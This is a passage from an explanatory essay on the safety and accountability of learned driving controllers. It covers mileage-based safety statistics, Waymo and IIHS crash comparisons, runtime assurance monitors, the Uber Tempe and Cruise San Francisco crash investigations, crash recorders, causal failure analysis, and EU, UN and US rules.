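But these miles included at least one death. *Data*, a news article about Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The Waymo may not have been at fault, but the national rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one.

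Each death raises the distance required. The table extends the same calculation, using the probability of seeing that many deaths or fewer at the human rate.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 5 | 965 million |
| 10 | 1.56 billion |

If only the motorcyclist's death counts, 271.3 million miles give about 79% confidence that Waymo's fatality rate is below the 2013 national rate. The national rate is an imperfect benchmark because it covers motorways, rural roads and motorcycles as well as city streets.

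Measuring the death rate, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, requires data on many more deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Waymo would need more than forty years to drive that far at its spring 2026 pace. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises estimates of this kind because they use a bell-shaped distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and offers a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The criticism doesn't apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula.

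Safety engineers also disagree about how useful the calculation is. In a mailing-list exchange in December 2025, Phil Koopman called the RAND paper dated because later work had explored many limits to such a calculation. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the paper's questions and answers still hold, and that Kalra and Paddock acknowledge how little people can learn about actual safety from such calculations.

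### What the crash data show

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so the data on them are much stronger. Waymo compares its record with that of human drivers on similar streets:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

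In the first row, Waymo's cars had about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Chance can't plausibly explain that gap. Waymo chose the method and the benchmarks, but the crash reports are public, and American regulations require companies to report even very minor crashes. Many human drivers' crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo corrects for this only in the figures for any reported injury, so the other two rows probably understate its advantage.

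The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind people would normally report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo, over roughly 50 million driverless miles, and 4.06 for human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

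This is good evidence that a driving system can be safer than people on the streets where it works, even if nobody can read its weights. But the safety record belongs to one company's whole system, including its maps, lidar and radar, so it can't be credited to a learned planner alone. It is also weak evidence about other roads. Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, and *Data* reports that the company paused its freeway service in May 2026 to fix how its cars handle construction sites. A regulator couldn't repeat the comparison for most competitors because, as ConsumerAffairs points out, they don't have to disclose how far their cars drive without a driver.

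An average can also hide a particular fault. In Waymo's injury data, front-to-rear crashes show the smallest improvement of any type, at 88 compared with 169 for human drivers. Unnecessary braking would cause these crashes, but so would inattentive drivers behind a car that brakes for good reasons. Waymo's summary doesn't separate the two causes, so an investigator still has to examine a given stop to find out whether it was necessary.

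### What a software update does to the count

The formula assumes that F is the same in every mile. If a company retrains the controller, F may change, and strictly speaking the mile count restarts at zero. Drugs are a poor precedent for cars partly because a learned controller may change from one month to the next, while a drug such as aspirin remains the same molecule.

Suppose a company's vehicles drive 17 million miles a month and the company releases new software every month. Even if there are no deaths, the company can conclude with 95% confidence only that each version's death rate is below 3 / 17,000,000, or about 18 per 100 million miles, which is 16 times the rate for human drivers. Each version would be replaced before it had driven enough miles to show from deaths alone that it was as safe as human drivers.

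Injury crashes are more useful here. Over 17 million miles, human drivers would have about 64 of them at the benchmark rate, while Waymo's cars would have 11 at their average rate. A version as bad as human drivers would therefore stand out within weeks. The company would find out only after the extra crashes had happened, but it could limit the harm by updating a few cars first and stopping the release early.

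Miles driven by older versions can still be evidence about a new one. If an update changes only how the car pulls up to collect passengers, its record on motorcyclists probably still applies. But this requires knowing what the update changed, which is hard to establish for a retrained network because one repair can interfere with another. Engineers can compare the new version's choices with the old one's by rerunning recorded scenes, but only for the scenes they have. These limits are a good practical reason to want some understanding of a controller even when its overall record is excellent.

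Another limit is that fleet data comes only after a car is on the road. It can justify keeping the car there, but a regulator has to decide whether to allow the first million miles without it. Waymo describes its crash data as retrospective validation and uses separate methods to judge whether its system is ready.

### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

Engineers can also limit what a learned controller does instead of trying to understand it. In this approach, called runtime assurance, they add a backup controller simple enough to check and a monitor that switches between the two controllers. In a car, the learned controller drives as long as the backup could still bring the car to a safe stop after the next command.

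For a stationary obstacle, the backup needs a distance of at least

d = vt + v² / 2a

where v is the car's speed, t the delay before the brakes take hold and a the rate of braking. Suppose t is half a second and a is 7 m/s². The car is doing 15 m/s with an obstacle 26 metres ahead, and the learned controller wants to accelerate at 2 m/s². The monitor looks a tenth of a second ahead. By then the car would be doing 15.2 m/s with 24.5 metres left, and would need 24.1 metres to stop, so the monitor allows the command. If the learned controller keeps accelerating for another tenth of a second, the car will have 23.0 metres left and need 24.6. The monitor refuses this command and the backup brakes, while there is still just enough room.

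If the distance, the speed and the assumptions about the brakes are correct, the car can't hit the obstacle, whatever the learned controller does. This guarantee doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it still holds after retraining, unlike evidence from miles driven.

The backup can also fail because it never receives the distance to an obstacle. If both controllers rely on the same perception network, neither can react to a pedestrian the network misses. A separate radar or lidar makes this less likely, but it may detect an object without showing whether it is a plastic bag or a child.

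The monitor also needs assumptions about how other people move. If it had to allow for a child running out from behind every parked van, the car would crawl through residential streets, but if it ignored that possibility, it wouldn't protect a child who did run out. Engineers have to choose assumptions somewhere in between, and the guarantee holds only when people move in the ways those assumptions allow.

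Unnecessary braking is even harder for a monitor to handle. The monitor above checks whether the car is too close to something, so it allows the car to stop for the shadow of a bridge. A designer could add a rule that blocks hard braking unless the lidar also detects an obstacle, but it would also block necessary braking whenever the lidar failed. Braking isn't always a safe fallback either, particularly on a motorway with a lorry close behind.

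A good backup can also hide a fault, as when Motional's car stopped for a cyclist its planner had ignored. Engineers should therefore record every override and treat each one as a failure of the learned controller, even if no accident followed. These records accumulate much faster than crashes.

### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation has faced the problem of rare failures for longer than the car industry. Ladkin points out that two papers on aerospace systems reached the same conclusion as Kalra and Paddock more than two decades earlier. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure of a system on a large airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the same formula, engineers would need three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft, to demonstrate this with 95% confidence. Regulators therefore also examine how engineers developed the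 system. For conventional software, engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it.

A trained network breaks this chain because no line of code implements "detect the runway". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out a replacement called learning assurance in a 2024 concept paper. The developer must specify the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the training data are accurate and cover those conditions. The final tests must use separate data. The developer must also check that the network gives stable answers when its inputs change slightly, and that it behaves the same way on the aircraft's own computer. A regulator can use the resulting documents to trace how the network was developed, but not to find out why it produces a particular output.

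EASA deals with explanations separately and asks for different ones depending on who needs them. Engineers and accident investigators need to know how the system reached its results, and they need recorded flight data. Pilots need relevant, understandable information early enough to use it. This fits the evidence from the studies of operators.

EASA's concept paper accepts that these explanations may not always succeed. If developers can't explain a controller well enough, the paper calls for other safeguards, such as a monitor or a conventional backup, to make up for the limited understanding.

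EASA's 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, not ones that fly without human oversight. It also requires developers to freeze the network before approval, which excludes controllers that keep learning in flight. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on its first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI in aviation.

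## Who can be held to account when an opaque controller does harm?

After a machine injures someone, courts have to decide who should pay. They can sometimes order a company to pay without learning why its controller acted as it did, but investigators need to know the cause to prevent another accident. In two well-documented crashes, investigators could find much of the cause because the cars had separate stages for perception, prediction and planning.

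### The test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent American agency, investigated the crash. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a timeline from the car's logs:

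| Seconds before impact | Label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
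| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the object's label changed, so each new label left the woman with no history of movement. The designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Investigators could explain why the car didn't slow down by comparing the labels with these design rules, without interpreting any weights.

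We can also work out from the logs when braking would have helped. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s and had about 22 metres left. Stopping in that distance requires decelerating at v² / 2d, or about 8.4 m/s². Police estimated that the car could manage about 9 m/s² on that road, but Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s². That wasn't enough to avoid a collision, and the software didn't brake hard to soften the impact either. It suppressed braking for a second, a feature meant to prevent violent reactions to false alarms, then sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

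A correct prediction of her path 2.6 seconds before impact would have left the car about 50 metres, enough to stop with a deceleration of 4 m/s². That figure ignores the delay before the brakes take hold. Because of this delay, braking 1.2 seconds before impact would probably only have reduced the severity of the crash.

After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's history when the label changed. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before impact. That prediction is the company's own claim, but engineers could at least see which rule to change.

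The timeline doesn't show why the perception software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. Investigators didn't need to know this to explain the crash, because discarding an object's history when its label changed was dangerous, whatever caused the change.

### The robotaxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her trapped underneath. Cruise commissioned two reports and later filed them with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical cause.

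Exponent's engineers went through the logs frame by frame and found that the car had detected the pedestrian more than 38 seconds before hitting her and had correctly classified her. Its planner checked whether she or the Nissan would cross the car's own path, but not whether they would hit each other. After the Nissan struck her, the car tracked her only intermittently and had her position wrong at the moment of impact. The collision software therefore recorded a side collision, which triggered a manoeuvre to pull over instead of an emergency stop.

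The car was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed. But the map showed the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so the software rejected the position and started the car moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped. The pedestrian's body resisted the movement and made a wheel slip. The software treated the slip as a malfunction and stopped the car, without detecting the person underneath.

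Once engineers had found the false "side collision" label, they could change the software that produced it. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 copies of the software and describes an update that would have kept the car stationary. The company estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles in total, so the company probably would not have found the fault from its collision rate alone.

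Even with detailed logs, experts disagreed about the car's driving before the impact. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided the pedestrian. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, used the same material to criticise the car. While the pedestrian was crossing its lane, the car accelerated by about 8 mph because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. He also emphasised Exponent's finding that the car could have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. Both could be right, because Exponent compared the car with a human driver and Koopman compared it with what a computer could have done. The logs can't be used to decide which standard a company should have to meet.

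Cruise also controlled the evidence. Exponent relied on the company's documents, staff and visualisation software, and the public version of its analysis has many redactions. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors, and that the law firm's report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

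Regulators also had trouble learning what the company already knew. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. In meetings that day, staff played or tried to play a full video for officials, but in several they didn't mention the dragging. In three meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead, but called Cruise's approach to the meetings fundamentally flawed.

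California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars. The chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and later laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In 2024 Cruise also agreed to pay $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, and a $500,000 criminal fine, both for incomplete or false reports rather than for how the car had driven.

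### What would an end-to-end network have left?

Suppose the car in Tempe had used a single network to turn sensor data into steering and braking. Its log might have contained the images, the speed and the commands. Investigators could have established that the woman was within range of the sensors for more than five seconds and that the car didn't brake. But the log would have contained no labels or predicted paths, so they couldn't have told from it whether the network had failed to detect her, misjudged where she was going, or detected her correctly and failed to respond.

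They could learn more if the company had saved the sensor data and the exact version of the network. They could run the network again with the bicycle removed, or with the woman on a crosswalk, and check whether it braked. They could also use probes and steering to test whether the network had detected a pedestrian and whether that affected the brakes. These tests might identify what made the difference, but they wouldn't produce a written rule that engineers could change.

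Some end-to-end systems, such as UniAD, still produce labels and predicted paths, and some driving models generate text explanations of their actions. These outputs would be weaker evidence than the timeline from Tempe, because the car's actions may not depend on them.

The Cruise car already had this problem on a smaller scale. Exponent describes the car's prediction system as an end-to-end deep learning model. The logs contain the model's prediction that the pedestrian would leave the lane in time, but the prediction doesn't show why the model made it. Investigators could treat the prediction as one step in a longer sequence only because other software used it in known ways.

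### Flight recorders for robots

In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", modelled on the flight recorders in aircraft. It would continuously save sensor readings and relevant parts of the robot's internal state, and timestamp each entry. They consider such a recorder essential for investigating accidents, and they see those investigations as essential for public trust in robots.

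It's less clear what "internal state" should include for a large network. Suppose a network has 32 layers, with 4,096 activations per layer for each of 300 tokens. That is about 39 million numbers per run, or 79 megabytes at two bytes each. At ten runs a second, the recorder would have to save almost 0.8 gigabytes every second.

A recorder can save the inputs, the version of the network and any random numbers the network used, so that investigators can recompute the activations later if they have suitable hardware and software. The weights are then part of the evidence, and a company that deletes old versions after an update may also destroy what investigators need to study earlier crashes.

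In 2022 the IEEE, an international engineering association, published IEEE 7001, a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems. It grades transparency from 0 to 5, with separate scales for users, the general public, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A robot with a good recorder could therefore score well for investigators but badly for users if it can't answer their questions. The standard is voluntary, but buyers and regulators can use it to specify the transparency they want.

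### Searching a crash for its causes

Even with a good record of the crash, investigators still have to determine which parts of the scene caused it. A common test in philosophy and law is whether the harm would have happened without a given event. This test can miss a cause when something else was also enough, as with the car that would brake for its camera alone or for its lidar and radar together. Investigators can handle such cases with the theory of actual causality, by also checking what would have happened under other combinations of events.

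*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) applied this theory to a simulated car with a neural-network controller. The researchers, most of them at King's College London, start with a run in which the car hits an obstacle. Their program removes some of the obstacles that the car observed, runs the simulation again, and checks whether the car still hits the same one. Hitting a different obstacle doesn't count, because it wouldn't explain the original crash. The program looks for a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when all the others are removed. The researchers call this set a sufficient explanation.

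Ten observed obstacles have 1,024 possible subsets, so testing them all soon becomes slow. A faster method first removes obstacles at random to find small groups whose removal prevents the crash. An obstacle in a group of two gets a responsibility score of 1/2, and one in a group of three gets 1/3. The program then adds obstacles to an empty track, starting with those that scored highest, until the crash happens again. It can also trim the resulting list by testing all its subsets.

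The researchers tested both methods on 32 simulated crashes. The table gives the median number of simulation runs per crash, including 200 random removals for the faster method.

| Obstacles on the track | All subsets | Guided search, trimmed | Guided search, untrimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 237 | 205 |
| 9 | 192 | 342 | 206 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 335 | 207 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 399 | 207 |

With trimming, the guided search found an explanation of the smallest possible size every time. On tracks with few obstacles, it was slower than trying every subset, but with 15 obstacles it was almost three times as fast. The Brighter Side of News' *Why do self-driving cars crash?* repeats the team's claim that the method saves "orders of magnitude" of computation. The largest saving in the study was about elevenfold, from an untrimmed search with 100 random removals. That search listed a median of 9.5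 obstacles when three were enough.

A sufficient explanation helps engineers reproduce a crash, but it may not show them how to prevent it. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause a crash. Removing only obstacle 3 doesn't prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough to cause it. Removing both 1 and 3 does. The researchers call a minimal set of obstacles whose removal prevents the crash a necessary explanation, and a crash can have several.

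Removing an obstacle is also a drastic change. Yaacov (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, therefore considers how large a change would have avoided the failure. For example, a crash that would have been avoided if a van had been parked half a metre further from the lane would count differently from one that would have required moving the van ten metres.

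These methods don't require access to the network's weights, so an outside investigator could use them if the company supplied a working copy of the controller. But they need a simulator that reproduces the crash, and the first study used only simple tracks with stationary obstacles. They also identify parts of the scene without explaining why the controller responds to them. In Tempe, such a search might have shown that the car would have braked for the woman if she hadn't had her bicycle, but it wouldn't have revealed the discarded history.

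The choice of what to vary also limits what the search can find. The first study varies the obstacles but not the controller, so a similar search in Tempe could not have identified a decision by Uber as a cause. NTSB investigators examined Uber's decisions as well as the scene, and found that the car's factory-fitted emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. When Volvo, which built the car, simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, its braking system avoided hitting her in 17.

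### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". He reasoned that people can fairly hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person can control it and predict its behaviour well enough. But a machine that learns may act in ways neither its builder nor its operator could have predicted. If it stores what it has learned in the weights of a network, they can't look up its rules in advance either. On this view, society has to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

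The Tempe crash is a poor example of this gap. The NTSB found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation. Managers could have corrected these failings without knowing what any network had learned. A better example would be a car that passes every reasonable test and then brakes for a rare kind of shadow that nobody had thought to test.

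The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has warned of a different danger, that people will blame someone who had little control. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In these cases, the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

The events after the Tempe crash partly fit this description. Arizona prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Yet she had more control than Elish's term suggests. She spent about a third of the journey looking down towards her phone, and the NTSB found that if she had been paying attention, she would probably have had time to avoid the woman or make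 the impact less severe.

The company had also made her job harder. It had recently cut the number of operators per car from two to one, and the software gave no alert when it suppressed braking. Investigators named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and the company's failings as contributing factors. This ranking doesn't establish who was most at fault, because the agency doesn't assign blame and American law bars its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages.

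Critics of Matthias reply that builders and deployers remain answerable because they chose to use a system they couldn't fully predict. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that the technology doesn't make a responsibility gap inevitable, and that whether one arises depends on how people design machines and divide up responsibility for them.

Much of this dispute depends on what a person has to foresee to be held responsible. An engineer may be unable to predict that a car will brake for a particular shadow, but can predict that a network trained on recordings will have some unknown faults. The company can decide how much to test the car, whether to add a backup and where to let it drive. Similarly, people who use explosives are still responsible for the harm they cause, even if they couldn't predict where each stone would land.

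This is a good reason to make the company investigate, repair the fault and compensate the victims, but a weaker reason to call anyone guilty. If a learned controller causes fewer deaths than any readable alternative, choosing it may be the right decision, even though it will sometimes kill people for reasons nobody can explain. If a readable controller would have worked equally well, choosing the learned one is much harder to defend. So there may still be cases in which nobody deserves blame, but the company can be required to compensate the victims in those cases too.

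### What does the law demand?

Laws can require an explanation of what a controller did, a record of it, or only a result, such as compensation. The main European, international and American rules for cars and robots ask mostly for records and results:

| Rule | What it demands |
|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | A result: compensation for damage from defects, with disclosure of evidence |
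| EU AI Act, Articles 12 to 14 | A record, output that users can interpret, and human oversight |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation, but only of certain decisions about people |
| EU Machinery Regulation | A record of safety-related decisions, among other safety requirements |
| UN Regulations 157 and 160 | A record |
| US Standing General Order on crash reporting | A report that a crash happened and how |

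### Compensation without an explanation

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to write it into national law. The 1985 directive continues to cover older products. The new directive counts software as a product, and manufacturers can be liable for a defect even if they weren't careless. The injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which could be very hard with a network that nobody can read.

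Once an injured person has presented enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the injured person shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the directive only requires the injured person to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The directive's introductory text gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and says that people don't have to explain how an AI system works to show that they face this difficulty.

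Suppose a passenger is injured when a car brakes hard under a bridge on an empty road. The manufacturer hands over the video, the logs and the network, but no expert can work out why the car braked. The passenger could argue that braking hard for no visible reason is an obvious malfunction, or at least makes a defect likely. The manufacturer could try to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that there was debris on the road. But if it can't explain its own controller, it may have little evidence to offer. The directive doesn't require an explanation, but a manufacturer without one can find it harder to avoid paying damages.

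Courts still have to decide how likely a defect must be and when proof becomes excessively difficult. Manufacturers also have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, though national law can remove this defence. They may try to use it for faults hidden in a network. But it depends on what anyone could have discovered, not on what the company knew, and researchers already have ways to test whether a network responds to shadows.

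### How far the AI Act reaches

The AI Act comes closer to requiring explanations. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. Under Article 13, providers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output. Under Article 14, providers must design them so that people can understand their abilities and limits, and can override or stop them. None of these articles requires anyone to explain what individual weights do.

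An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 delayed these duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the role an AI system played in certain decisions about them, such as refusing them a loan, but it doesn't give an injured pedestrian the right to find out why a car failed to brake.

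Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to cars or aircraft, which are left to vehicle and aviation law. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules in those fields, but Articles 12 to 14 don't themselves set a car manufacturer's duties.

The rules are different for machinery, which includes factory robots. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied directly to AI used as a safety component in machinery. A separate Machinery Regulation also applies from 20 January 2027. For safety systems whose behaviour changes through machine learning, it requires manufacturers to make it possible to record data about safety-related decisions, and to keep the data for a year. With an end-to-end network, this record might contain little more than inputs and outputs.

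### Recorders and crash reports

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant supervision by the driver. The car must record when the system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre. These records help to establish whether the person or the system was driving, which matters if people might otherwise blame the nearest human, but they don't show why the system acted as it did.

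UN Regulation 160 sets requirements for event data recorders, which save measurements such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash. The EU has required these recorders in all new cars since July 2024. American regulations don't require them, but do standardise what they record if a manufacturer installs them.

American companies have to report crashes that involve automated driving systems. Under NHTSA's Standing General Order, as amended in June 2025, a company has five days to report the most serious ones. It must describe the crash, but it doesn't have to explain the controller. Cruise reported its San Francisco crash the next day under an earlier version of the order. As Smith notes, the company's earlier reports left out the dragging, but its 30-day report mentioned it.

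An ordinary event data recorder would also have been of limited use in Tempe. Many of these recorders save only the last five seconds before a crash, and the car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. A rule that NHTSA finalised in 2024 extends this to 20 seconds, which would have covered the whole approach. But the recorder would still have saved the car's speed and braking, not the changing labels the software gave the woman, which explained why the car didn't stop.
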